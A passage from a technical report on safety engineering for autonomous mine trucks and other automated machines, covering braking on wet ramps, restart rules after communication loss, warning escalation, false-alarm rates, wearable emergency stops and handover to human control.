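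By the reasoning applied earlier to injury-free hours, a detector would have to find a person about 30,000 times in a row for testing alone to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. The trials would also have to resemble the real site, because 30,000 successful trials with a standing adult would be very little evidence that the detector can find a child lying down. KAN wants test dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothing, standing, kneeling and lying down.

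KAN concluded in June 2025 that current assistance systems on farm machines, which help a driver notice people, are not safe enough to protect people around a driverless machine. It also wants the tractor's safety system to cover any attached implement, because a wide implement can hit someone the tractor itself would miss.

The difficulties go beyond perception. De Koning and Ghabcheloo (2023), in *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, identify six areas in which automated machines struggle to meet European safety rules. These include behaviour derived from data, algorithmic failures, faults that arise while the machine is running and the limits of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). A buyer should ask what evidence supports the detector itself, because a certificate for the camera's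 electronics doesn't provide it.

### A safety reasoning module for a tree harvester

An ordinary safety function gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. When someone interrupts a light curtain, the machine stops, whatever else is happening. The safety reasoning module that de Koning proposes would assess the risk while the machine runs, using sensor data and either rules or AI, and choose a response to suit the situation, such as slowing or stopping the machine. The module would evaluate and coordinate, and the ordinary safety functions would carry out the response.

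*Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo, 2025) examines whether such a module could work on a cut-to-length harvester, a forestry machine that fells trees and cuts them into logs. It focuses on automating log feeding, in which the machine moves the stem along for inspection. The supervisor currently has to be in the cab for this inspection, so a failure could seriously injure the person who is supposed to intervene.

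The module was meant to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger, according to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025). A stem moving at 4 m/s could travel up to 2 m in that time. Few people could notice a fault, judge it and press a button as quickly. In the robot experiments described earlier, the average response time was 0.53 s, excluding the time the machine needs to stop.

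In their evaluation, De Koning and colleagues found that existing hardware and software limited what the module could do under machine safety standards, and concluded that the desired risk reduction might not be feasible for the harvester. The university was more hopeful in its announcement and suggested that the idea could be adapted for mining and construction, but added that someone still has to build the module to find out whether it is useful.

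The requirements are so hard to meet partly because of the weakest-part rule. If the brakes act only when the module triggers them, the module becomes part of the safety function and has to be as dependable as the rest of it. A more cautious design would let the module add slowdowns and stops but never cancel the fixed ones. This would lose some of the productivity expected from flexible responses, but an error in the module's reasoning could not disable an existing protection.

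### When braking makes a truck slide

The wet-road incidents in the Western Australian files show the risk of a control system that brakes in response to every problem. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that a truck may have "operated as designed" and still have responded badly, because emergency braking may not be the best action during a slide. In May 2018, a truck slid on a wet waste ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side when it reached dry ground.

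On a slope of angle θ, tyres that are sliding with a friction coefficient μ slow a truck at a rate of

g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ramp in the July 2017 slide described earlier sloped at 7 degrees, and the truck lost its last 9 km/h in four seconds. This gives a μ of just under 0.2. On level ground, the same surface would have slowed the truck at about 1.8 m/s², three times as quickly as on the ramp. If μ had been below about 0.12, the truck would not have slowed at all, however hard it braked. The surface may have been even more slippery than the estimate suggests, because an earth bank helped stop the truck.

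At the braking rate from that slide, the truck in the worked example could stop within its 60 m detection range only if it was travelling at about 30 km/h or less, compared with 52 km/h in the dry. The lower figure also assumes that the truck stays in its lane, which it may not do if its wheels lock, because it then can't steer.

The main remedy is therefore to slow the truck before it reaches the slippery section. At the Jimblebar mine in March 2019, an empty truck lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h when they collided, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The weather had arrived so suddenly that BHP had not restricted the fleet's speed. While it investigated, the regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide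 in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reported that the state's code of practice gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather.

If a person has to impose a speed restriction, it will come late in a sudden storm. The control system could impose one automatically when the reading from a rain gauge or a truck's wheel-slip sensor crosses a set limit, and if one truck slips, the system could slow every other truck on that ramp. It could also restrict speed where the water cart has passed, since it already records the cart's location. The supervisor would still need reports from the road.

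Once a truck is sliding, the control system should brake only as hard as the tyres can grip, keep the truck steering along its lane and hold other traffic back. Extra distance between trucks makes this more likely to work. In February 2020, one autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain.

Drivers lose traction too, so removing automation would not solve the problem. Earthmovers Magazine describes a loaded haul truck that lost traction on a slight downhill slope and stopped about 50 m from a waiting truck. The New South Wales regulator, concerned about a rise in such incidents, recommended considering speed limiters, speed monitoring and alarms.

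### Loads, legs and steering

Some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly even on dry, level ground. If a crane carriage moving at 1 m/s stops dead with a load on 10 m of rope, the load swings about 1 m past it and may hit someone who was standing clear. If the carriage instead slows evenly over one full swing of the load, which takes about 6 s and 3 m of travel, the load swings forward only about 0.3 m and ends up hanging almost still. The automatic stop should therefore start early enough for the carriage to slow gradually. The hoist also needs a brake that grips by itself when the power fails, so that cutting the power can't drop the load.

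A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so an immediate power cut makes it fall. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events involving humanoid robots into 12 types of accident. The most common type was a fall onto a person, with 18 events. Another six events were mishaps during stopping or restarting. Half of the events came from online videos and the rest from research papers and company reports, so these figures don't show how often falls happen at work.

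Falls also leave little time. In the videos, the sequence leading to one took about 1.2 s, from a small slip of the foot to a sudden twist of the torso and a sideways shift of the centre of mass. Wen proposes that the robot should act on such signs before a fall becomes unavoidable, and estimates the probability of an accident as

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m−b)))

Here m is the number of different warning signs within a short period, q is how often they occur, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Several different signs raise the estimate, P, much more than one repeated sign does. With three different signs, P reaches about 0.8, and the robot moves more cautiously as P rises. Wen demonstrated this only in a simulation and chose the constants to show that the method could work, so the method isn't ready to be used for protecting people. In the meantime, a robot could lower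 itself into a crouch before the power goes off. People should also stay farther away than the robot could reach if it fell.

A vehicle that can no longer steer properly has to stop, but it needs to keep its direction until it does. Comparing the commands of two steering controllers can reveal a fault, but not which controller is faulty. Averaging the commands would still steer the vehicle halfway toward the faulty one. Malm and colleagues describe using a third controller and following the majority, or switching to a secondary system that is lightly used and therefore less likely to have failed. A slow machine can simply hold its last direction while it brakes.

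Fraunhofer IESE cites disaster-response robots and vehicles climbing steep hills as further examples of machines that can't easily stop. For each machine, the designer needs to choose a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the action that most safely takes the machine from where it is to a safe state.

| Machine | Danger of an abrupt stop | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck on a wet ramp | Slides, turns or rolls over | Slow before the ramp; brake within the available grip |
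| Crane with a suspended load | Load swings or drops | Slow gradually; hold the load with a brake that needs no power |
| Two-legged robot | Falls onto someone | Crouch first, then cut the power |
| Fast vehicle with a steering fault | Leaves its path while braking | Switch to secondary steering and brake |

### The cost of nuisance stops

If each truck in a fleet of 20 makes one nuisance stop per 12-hour shift, the mine will have 14,600 such stops a year. At the $200 per stop assumed earlier, they would cost $2.9 million. A manager may be tempted to reduce that cost by making the sensors less sensitive, which would also make them miss more people.

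The two-layer scheme is a better way to save money because slowing down gives the sensors more time to check what they have detected. In the example, the truck first detects the object at 60 m and takes about 7 s to come within 10 m of it. At a steady 40 km/h, it would have had to begin stopping within 2.6 s of the first detection. If the object turns out to be dust, the slowed truck can speed up again, having lost only a few seconds.

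Designers can also adapt the safety margin to the situation. Fraunhofer IESE argues that designers often assume the worst case everywhere, so rare events restrict the machine all the time. It describes a method that estimates the likelihood of a risky situation, such as a pedestrian nearby, and adjusts the machine's safety settings accordingly. The machine can also compare detections with a map and reject implausible ones.

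Rejecting implausible detections could be dangerous on a mixed site. The system may classify a person as implausible because the map shows no people there, but that person is in particular danger because nobody has planned for them. An implausible detection should therefore still slow the truck, even if it isn't enough to stop it.

Frequent stops also change how workers interpret a stationary truck. WorkSafe WA suggested that earlier communication problems may have desensitised the operators who tried to board two stopped trucks, which then moved off. A site should record the cause of every stop, because supervisors can't tell a useful safeguard from a faulty one by counting stops alone. It should also fix the most common causes, especially dirty sensors, outdated maps and weak radio coverage.

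### Drivers who count on the truck to stop

A dependable automatic stop can create the opposite problem. In the January 2018 near miss described earlier, a light vehicle passed less than 10 m in front of a braking truck. The truck had already begun to turn, and its planned path was showing on the site awareness system. The mine found the event only in a replay.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the driver did not see a haul truck at that distance, and warn that relying on a truck to stop could kill someone if the truck lost traction. If the truck had been turning at 20 km/h, it would have needed about 11 m to stop on a dry road, given the delay and braking rate from the worked example, and about 28 m at the braking rate in the July 2017 slide. Seeing trucks stop in time on dry days does not teach a driver how they stop in the rain.

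Over-reliance can cancel out the benefit of the stop. If the stop fails to prevent one in 20 of the collisions that would otherwise happen, drivers would have to cut in front of trucks 20 times as often to cause as many collisions as before. If it fails to prevent four in ten, they would have to do so only two and a half times as often. Seven of the 18 reported encroachments ended in collisions, which suggests that the higher failure rate is possible, though mines report mostly the serious cases.

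The mine can use the trucks' records to catch the habit early. Each time a truck brakes for a manned vehicle, the mine can check whether the driver had right of way and talk to the driver that shift. It should treat the event as a near miss even if the truck stopped with room to spare. At intersections where drivers keep cutting in, a boom gate would prevent it.

### When communication fails

The limit on how long a machine may keep moving after losing communication can vary across a site. A truck on a gated road might continue for several seconds, while one approaching a shared intersection should stop before entering it.

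The limit can also be a distance. If traffic control has already reserved the next 100 m for a truck and kept other machines out, the truck could drive to the end of that section before stopping, which would let it clear a wet ramp or an intersection. This is safe only if people and manned vehicles can't enter the section, because a reservation in the control system won't stop a driver who ignores it. The supervisor also can't call the truck back, so field workers need a stop button that works without the main network.

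Manned vehicles can also lose contact with the control system. A light vehicle travelling at 40 km/h when it lost contact could be anywhere within 111 m of its last known position 10 seconds later. The control system should keep autonomous trucks out of that growing area until the vehicle reports again or someone confirms where it is. If the system deleted the vehicle from the map, the road would look clear even though the vehicle might still be on it.

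### The reversing collision and the rules for restarting

On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one. According to a press account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the reversing truck had stopped when it lost communication. When the Wi-Fi returned, its laser scanner detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that its rear corner hit the other truck's cab. Nobody was hurt.

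*Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the collision did not result from "any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree and think some failure involving the communication link did occur. The public accounts don't explain why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle. It may have resumed an old command, lost track of the obstacle or received a new command from someone who didn't know about the parked truck.

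Good restart rules would cover all three possibilities. In the Queensland collision described earlier, the autonomous truck also began reversing after communications returned, and it hit an excavator behind it. In each case the stop worked and the restart caused the damage. A person in the parked truck's cab, or in a light vehicle behind the reversing truck, could have died.

A machine should therefore never restart just because the signal has returned. The system should cancel the interrupted task so that the truck can't continue with a plan that was safe only before the interruption. The truck then needs a new route, checked against the current positions of people and vehicles, and a fresh scan in the direction of travel. If the scan finds an obstacle, the truck must remain stopped until someone has dealt with it. A supervisor shouldn't override the detection remotely unless they can see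 the whole path.

The machine should also wait when an obstacle vanishes from its sensors, because the obstacle may be a person who has crouched beside a wheel. Fraunhofer IESE gives a person's disappearance as an example of a "surprise", a mismatch between what the machine predicted and what it detects.

A supervisor who had to approve every restart would get a stream of routine requests and might stop checking them, so this rule may be less safe in practice than in theory. Malm and colleagues allow automatic recovery if a risk assessment shows that it is safe. Automatic recovery suits stops where the system has tracked the cause until it was gone, such as a vehicle that crossed the road and drove off.

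| Reason for the stop | Before the machine moves again | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| A tracked vehicle crossed the path | Tracking and sensors both show that it has left | The machine, if the risk assessment allows it |
| A person was in the path | The person confirms they are clear, and tracking or sensors agree | The supervisor |
| A person or object vanished from the sensors | Someone checks all round the machine | The supervisor |
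| Communication failed | The link is stable, the old task is cancelled and a new route is clear | The supervisor |
| The truck slid | Someone inspects the road and the truck | The supervisor, at a reduced speed |
| Someone pressed an emergency stop | Everyone who pressed a button clears the stop | The supervisor, with a separate start command |

A horn before moving off gives people a last chance to get clear, if the machine then waits long enough. Someone standing in front of the middle of a truck 9 m wide has to walk 4.5 m, which takes 2.8 s at 1.6 m/s. If they need another 2.5 s to notice and understand the horn, the truck should wait at least 5 or 6 s. A technician on the truck's ladder may need longer to climb down, so the horn can't replace the checks.

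## Warning people early enough to act

A horn before a restart gives people one warning, a few seconds ahead. A truck that is already moving needs an escalation, a planned sequence of warnings and actions that get stronger as danger grows or a warning goes unanswered. The usual steps are to inform people that a machine is coming, warn anyone in its way, require them to acknowledge the warning, slow the machine, and stop it if nobody answers. Each step needs a deadline, because otherwise the truck could still be waiting for an answer when it is too late to stop.

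### Working backwards from the last safe moment

Suppose a worker is standing on a haul road, 8 m from safety, as a truck approaches at 8 m/s (29 km/h). The worker takes 2 s to react and, at 1.6 m/s, another 5 s to walk clear. The truck covers 56 m in those 7 s, so it must trigger the warning when it is at least 56 m away. It can start its own stop much later, because with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s², it needs only 20 m.

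A truck that triggers the warning at 56 m reaches the 20 m mark 4.5 s later, when the worker is still in its path. It then stops automatically, even though the worker responded promptly. For the worker to be clear before the truck has to brake, the warning must come 20 m earlier, at 76 m. That is beyond the 60 m range of the sensors in the earlier example, so the system would have to rely on tracking and the truck's planned route.

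The table shows one possible sequence for this truck. It allows 4 s for an acknowledgement, because a slow response in the sprayer experiment took 3.7 s.

| Step | Truck's distance from the worker | Time from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inform: lights and displays show the truck's route | 120 m | 5.5 s before |
| Warn: an alarm sounds and tells the worker where to go | 76 m | 0 s |
| Require acknowledgement: the time to answer runs out | 44 m | 4 s |
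| Slow: with no answer, the truck brakes to 4 m/s | 44 to 28 m | 4 to 6.5 s |
| Stop: the truck brakes to a standstill if the worker is still in the way | 6 m | 12 s |

At full speed, the truck would have to begin stopping 7 s after the warning. Slowing down extends that to 12 s, so even someone who takes 6 s to notice the alarm can walk clear in time. The distances leave no gap between the worker and the stopped truck, so a site has to add clearance to each distance.

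An acknowledgement shows only that the worker has noticed the alarm. If it cancelled the automatic stop, a worker who pressed the button and then tripped would be worse off than one who never answered. The truck should therefore stop for anyone still in its path, whether or not they have answered. Pressing a button also takes time, so the system could accept the worker's movement towards safety as an answer.

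On a slippery road, the truck has to slow down first instead of waiting for an answer. At the deceleration of 0.6 m/s² estimated from the July 2017 slide, it would need 57 m to stop from 8 m/s, slightly more than the 56 m the worker needs to get clear.

When stopping causes little disruption, a system can stop the machines first and then warn people. *Chemist Eye* (2025) describes a monitoring system for laboratories where robots run the experiments. When the system detects someone without the required protective equipment, it freezes the mobile robots, plays several spoken alerts through the nearest loudspeaker and starts a 10-minute countdown. If the person still lacks the equipment when the countdown ends, it notifies staff. In tests, it froze the robots and notified staff every time it had detected the problem. The countdown can be that long because the robots are already still. A mine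 could use a similar countdown after a truck has stopped for someone who doesn't respond, although a person who may be hurt needs help much sooner.

A slowdown can also come too late to serve as a warning. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with a light that is green in normal operation, yellow when the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed and red when it stops. The slowdown zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the robot's table. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses it in less than 0.4 s, too little time to notice the yellow light and step back. The light shows workers what state the robot is in, but their safety depends on the stop. The system is a research prototype without safety certification.

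### From entering the zone to clearing the alert

In the mine demonstration described earlier, a loader slows down when a maintenance worker enters the autonomous zone, without waiting for an answer. While the worker walks to the safe place shown in the alert, the fleet control system reserves the loader's route and keeps other autonomous vehicles off it, according to Malm and colleagues.

Detecting the worker and sending the warning takes time. If it takes 1 s, a machine travelling at 8 m/s covers another 8 m, so the system must detect the worker when the machine is 84 m away for the warning to arrive at 76 m. The safe place must also be close, because each additional 8 m of walking adds 5 s, in which the machine covers 40 m at full speed or 20 m at half speed. Directing the worker to a distant shelter could be worse than directing them to a gap in the nearest earth bank.

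The worker then clears the alert from the safe place. Malm and colleagues consider a manual switch or light curtain dependable enough to reach PL d for this confirmation. The tracking check needs dependable location data, which is harder to obtain, especially from sensors on the machine. The system may also need to identify the person at the switch, because otherwise a colleague could clear the alert while the worker is still on the road.

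A phone-like device could show the worker the safe place, identify them and let them ask for access. Malm and colleagues think making such a device meet PL d would be difficult. The device could therefore carry the message, while a fixed switch at the safe place releases the machine. If the worker's reported position jumps to somewhere they could not have reached, the tracking may be faulty, and the machine should stay slow or stop until someone finds the worker.

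The automatic stop remains almost as important when people have more time to escape. Malm and colleagues say that a realistic chance of escape could lower the required performance level from d to c, but that such a chance may be hard to justify.

### Whom to warn first

The first warning should go to the person who can get out of danger soonest, which in the example is the worker on the road. A supervisor alerted first would have to understand the alert and radio the worker, which could use up most of the 7 s. The supervisor should get the alert at the same time, but neither the worker's warning nor the truck's slowdown should depend on the supervisor's answer.

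When an approaching machine has a driver, both the driver and the worker on foot need a warning. Chan, Louis and Albert (2020), in *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings*, tested a system for construction sites that alerts both. An autonomous truck has no driver to warn, so the truck has to slow down.

Some people can do little in response to a warning. Burgess-Limerick, in *Human-systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction fatalities*, counts 34 deaths in truck collisions at surface mines since 1990. In 11 cases, a truck drove over a light vehicle parked nearby, and in another six, it drove over one waiting at an intersection. Someone in a parked vehicle may have to start the engine and find a way out before they can move. For them, the truck's automatic stop and a rule against parking nearby matter more than an alarm.

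### Sound, vibration and light

A driver has to watch the road, so a warning shown only on a screen competes with the road for attention. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested spoken and visual warnings with 80 people in a driving simulator. Each warning told drivers to make way for an emergency vehicle and began about 18 s before the vehicle would pass. Drivers who heard the warning held up the emergency vehicle for an average of 3.4 s, compared with 5.4 s for those who saw the warning on the dashboard.

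An earlier simulator study, *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, found no difference between spoken and visual warnings, but the two also differed in language and wording, which may have hidden an effect. Weibull and colleagues used the same message for both, so their comparison is the better guide. However, a voice is easier to hear in a quiet simulator than beside a running excavator.

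Vibration can warn people where noise or darkness makes other signals unreliable. Sakhakarmi and Park (2022) found in *Improved Intrusion Accident Management Using Haptic Signals in Roadway Work Zone* that people perceived vibration messages well even when their sight and hearing were limited.

Roads & Bridges' *Could This New Alert System Prevent Work Zone Deaths?* describes another roadwork system, which vibrates a wearable device, sounds a siren and flashes a beacon when a vehicle's speed and path indicate a threat. It assesses vehicles from 400 feet (122 m) away. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 4.4 s, but the worker in the example needs 7 s. A haul truck at 40 km/h would take 11 s.

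Adding more warning channels doesn't help if the cab already has too many alarms. Burgess-Limerick observed frequent nuisance alarms in mine vehicles, along with sounds from the dispatch system, speed alerts and bucket alarms. Urgent sounds had no priority over the others, and radio conversations competed with all of them. He recommends removing unnecessary sounds and muting the radio during an alarm. The alarm should be a sound that gets the driver's attention, followed by a spoken instruction.

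### What the warning should say

A supplier interviewed by North American Mining also favours spoken instructions with simple graphics. But at three words a second, a nine-word message takes 3 s, and a truck moving at 8 m/s covers 24 m in that time. The message should therefore start with the action, as in "Go left, truck behind you". The truck's number and the reason for the alert can come later or go to the supervisor instead.

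A direction makes a warning more useful but riskier. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite earlier research in which a visual cue pointed to the location of a hazard in road videos. People found the hazard faster when the cue was right, but were much less accurate when it was wrong. If tracking is too imprecise to tell which side of the road a worker is on, "Truck approaching, stand clear" is safer than "Go left".

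Song and Wolfe also tested how much an earlier warning helps. They showed 46 drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to press a key as soon as they could tell which side a hazard was on. When beeps began as the hazard appeared, the drivers answered an average of 0.29 s later. When the beeps began half a second earlier, they answered 0.08 s after the hazard appeared. The extra half second of warning made their answers only about 0.2 s earlier, probably because the drivers still had to find the hazard after hearing a sound that didn't say where it was. At a work site, sounding an alarm 2 s sooner may not make people move 2 s sooner.

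Warnings can prevent many collisions at intersections. *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System* tested spoken warnings for drivers who had a green light but were about to meet a vehicle running the red. It reports that the warnings cut collisions by 75% and that earlier warnings worked better. One sentence in the paper gives collision rates of 66% with warnings and 16.5% without, but these figures must be reversed, because a 75% reduction requires a fall from 66% to 16.5%.

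### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a system detects 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where there is no danger. If one check in 1,000 involves a danger, 100,000 checks include 100 dangers. The system detects 99 of them but also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

In general, if danger is present in a share b of checks, the system detects a share d of dangers and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

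bd/(bd + (1−b)f)

Detecting more dangers barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the system never missed a danger, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

If a system checked once a minute, a worker on a 12-hour shift would get about seven false alarms, and a real one in roughly two shifts out of three. A system that made an independent check every second would produce more than 400 false alarms in the same shift. A buyer therefore needs to know both a system's error rate and how often it checks.

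One solution is to sound the alarm only when two sensors both detect a danger. If each has the same error rates and they fail independently, 91% of alarms will be real. The alarm will miss 2% of dangers instead of 1%, but the truck can still slow down when either sensor detects something, and both sensors will miss only one danger in 10,000. In practice, the gain will be smaller because the sensors don't fail independently. For example, a cloud of dust can interfere with a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

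Song and Wolfe note that warning earlier may cause more false alarms. A truck 120 m away may turn away before it reaches the worker. The system can show a distant truck only on a display, where an error does little harm, and keep the loud alarm for a truck that is close and still approaching.

### How people respond to false alarms

A false first alert can strongly affect how people respond to the next one. In the emergency vehicle experiment, each driver received three alerts, one of which was false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the first real emergency vehicle for an average of 8.5 s, compared with 1.6 s for drivers whose first alert was real. By the final alert, when both groups had experienced one real and one false alert, the delays were similar, at 4.0 and 3.6 s.

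Weibull and colleagues had not told the drivers to expect such alerts, so the effect may be smaller among trained workers. The delays measure how long the emergency vehicle was stuck, so a site can't use them as reaction times. But they are a good reason to tune a warning system before giving it to workers, and to begin training with a real truck approaching at a safe distance.

The earlier study of emergency vehicle warnings found that a single false alarm made drivers slower to move over. Drivers who received two false alarms did no worse than those who received one.

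Song and Wolfe's second experiment, with 48 new drivers, was less encouraging. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 80% of the beeps were correct for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately than they did without them. Both systems were far more reliable than one whose alarms are right 9% of the time.

An imperfect alarm may still be useful at a mine. The drivers were watching short clips with full attention and judged most of them correctly anyway, so the beeps could add little. They also heard at least 20 false alarms in a session. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies with eight or fewer false alarms, in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often whatever the false-alarm rate. A distracted water cart driver who hears one false alarm a week may benefit much more.

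Weibull and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people responded to alarms while doing a difficult manual task. They responded less well when the task became harder or the alarms more frequent. They also matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, although some responded to every alarm and one responded to none. If workers did this matching with alarms that were right 9% of the time, they would ignore ten out of eleven, including most of the real ones.

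People can stop paying attention to an alarm without deciding to ignore it. In *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a researcher reports that brain measurements showed construction workers paying less attention to repeated alarms over time, although they still heard them. To find out whether an alarm still works, a site therefore has to observe whether people move when it sounds, rather than rely on a hearing test or a questionnaire.

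*Augmented Reality Warnings in Roadway Work Zones* (2024) found that people's reaction times to warnings differed between virtual reality and the real world. Before setting the warning distance, a site should therefore time its own workers, in their usual clothing and with the usual noise around them, rather than rely on simulator results.

### Silencing alarms for people who have seen the machine

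Many alarms are correct but redundant because the worker is already watching the machine. Chan and colleagues propose suppressing these. In their system, sensors on the hard hat record the worker's position and head direction, and the alarm sounds only if a machine is both too close and outside the worker's field of view.

The researchers first simulated a worker carrying material to an excavator while a dump truck drove around the site. Taking the worker's field of view into account cut redundant alarms by more than 77%. They then tried the hard hat in a few staged situations, including one where a car reversed towards a person facing away from it. The alarms worked as intended, but these trials were too limited to show whether the system would prevent accidents.

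The direction of someone's head is weak evidence that they have noticed a truck. Burgess-Limerick lists drivers who "looked but did not see" as a cause of truck collisions. In the simulation, looking at the machine disabled the alarm for 10 s. A truck at 8 m/s travels 80 m in that time, which is more than the warning distance in the worked example. A worker could glance at the truck, return to a repair and get no alarm before it arrived.

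A mine could use the idea more cautiously by making the alarm quieter when the worker faces the truck and restoring full volume after a second or two if the worker hasn't moved. The mine should never let a glance cancel the truck's slowdown or stop.

### Misreading, zooming and staring at the display

The site awareness display belongs to the first step of the sequence because it informs drivers who choose to look. Several drivers have relied on it at the last moment instead. In December 2014, according to incident summaries reproduced by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the driver of a light vehicle was concentrating on the display while approaching a Y-shaped intersection. The screen was between the front seats, outside the driver's view of the road. An autonomous truck braked hard, and the vehicles stopped about 4 m apart.

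The next month, another driver approaching an intersection saw the flashing light of an autonomous truck and checked the display to see where the truck was going. The truck's path wasn't visible on the screen, so the driver zoomed out. By then, both vehicles were entering the intersection and the truck's headlights were turning towards the light vehicle. Both braked and stopped 5 to 10 m apart. At 40 km/h, a driver who spends 2 s adjusting a screen travels 22 m without watching the road.

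In June 2019, the water cart driver misread the display and stopped 3 m from a truck. The driver had reason to rely on the display because a light tower shining at the windscreen made the intersection hard to see. Moving the light tower might have helped more than redesigning the display.

Drivers can also misjudge the situation when the display is correct. In the March 2016 collision described earlier, the water cart driver saw the truck on the screen but wrongly judged that there was enough room. A map shows where the truck is, but the driver has to estimate when the two vehicles will meet. A countdown or an instruction to wait would remove the need for that estimate.

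Sometimes a vehicle is missing from the system. In October 2018, a worker restarted an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of another truck, which could not stop in time. The restarted truck had not yet started broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab alerted the driver to this. A display should show whether the driver's own vehicle is visible to other vehicles, and the driver should wait until it is before moving.

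These cases suggest some inexpensive changes. The screen should be close to the driver's line of sight and zoom automatically to any truck whose path crosses the vehicle's route. If there is a conflict, an audible warning should sound even if the driver isn't looking at the screen. Drivers who need to adjust the display should first stop short of the intersection.

### Stop buttons that workers wear

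A worker carrying a stop button can respond to a warning by stopping the truck or by walking clear. If they take 2 s to press the button, a truck at 8 m/s covers 16 m before the stop signal is sent and another 20 m while stopping. The button therefore prevents a collision if the truck is at least 36 m away when the worker hears the warning, whereas walking clear requires at least 56 m. The table gives the shortest distance at which each response prevents a collision for the same worker and truck.

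| Truck's speed | Worker walks clear | Worker presses a wearable stop | Truck stops automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 28 m | 14 m | 6 m |
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 56 m | 36 m | 20 m |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 84 m | 66 m | 42 m |

Between 36 and 56 m, the button could save a worker who would not have time to walk clear. Training should therefore teach people to press first and then move. The advantage shrinks on a wet road, where the truck takes longer to stop.

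Buttons mounted on the machine are much harder to use. In *Proposal of a next-generation emergency stop system*, Fujitani, Oonishi and colleagues describe how hard it is to chase a driverless factory vehicle and press a small button on its side. The button may be close to the floor or hidden by an overhanging load, and people may hesitate to reach for it in case the load falls. Someone pinned by the vehicle may not be able to reach it.

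Their employer, the Japanese control equipment maker IDEC, has developed an "assisted" emergency stop. The worker wears a button that sends a radio signal to a receiver on the vehicle. The receiver activates a small drive inside the vehicle's ordinary emergency stop button, and the drive pulls the button in as if someone had pressed it. Anyone beside the vehicle can still press that button by hand.

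International standards assume that a person operates an emergency stop directly, so pressing the wearable button doesn't count as an emergency stop. But once the drive has pulled in the vehicle's button, the vehicle is in a standard emergency stop state and needs a manual reset. A stop command from a tablet would offer less protection, because a software fault could set the vehicle moving again.

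The wearable button stays down and keeps transmitting until the worker releases it. It stops every equipped vehicle within range, including any that arrive later, so a second vehicle can't come round a corner and hit someone who has just stopped the first. It also prevents a colleague from restarting the vehicle too early, because if they pull out the button on the vehicle, the drive pulls it back in. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* also presents protection against unexpected restarts as a main benefit, and reports that IDEC intends the device to be part of a larger safety system.

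A safety-rated radio link stops the machine whenever contact is lost, including when the worker walks out of range or the battery runs out. Fujitani and colleagues think these unintended stops are one reason such devices are not more common, so they chose ordinary radio, which transmits only when someone presses the button. Losing contact then doesn't stop the machine, but pressing the button does nothing if the battery is dead or the signal is blocked.

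For this reason, a site shouldn't rely on a button that uses ordinary radio to make a task acceptable. Malm and colleagues note that a wireless device must not be the only way to trigger an emergency stop, and that people must be able to tell an active device from an inactive one. Before going in, each worker can press the button at the gate and check that a test receiver responds. This will catch a flat battery, but not a place in the pit where the signal can't reach the truck.

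## Handing control between the machine and a person

After a stop button halts a truck on a haul road, somebody has to get it moving again. If the truck can't continue by itself, a person takes control and later gives it back. Each transfer of control between machine and person is called a handover.

A mixed site has to manage four kinds of handover. A moving machine may send an urgent alert for someone to take over because it can't handle a situation. A site may plan a change to manual control, for example before a truck enters the workshop. Someone may have to recover a machine that has stopped unexpectedly. Afterwards, the machine has to return to autonomous mode. Only the urgent alert requires someone to respond while the machine is moving. In the other cases the machine can stand still, and the main danger is that people misunderstand what it is about to do.

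### How quickly people answer an urgent request

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after a request. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 s, but means for groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to hurry.

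Comparisons within the same experiment give the best idea of what speeds people up or slows them down.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at something else with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
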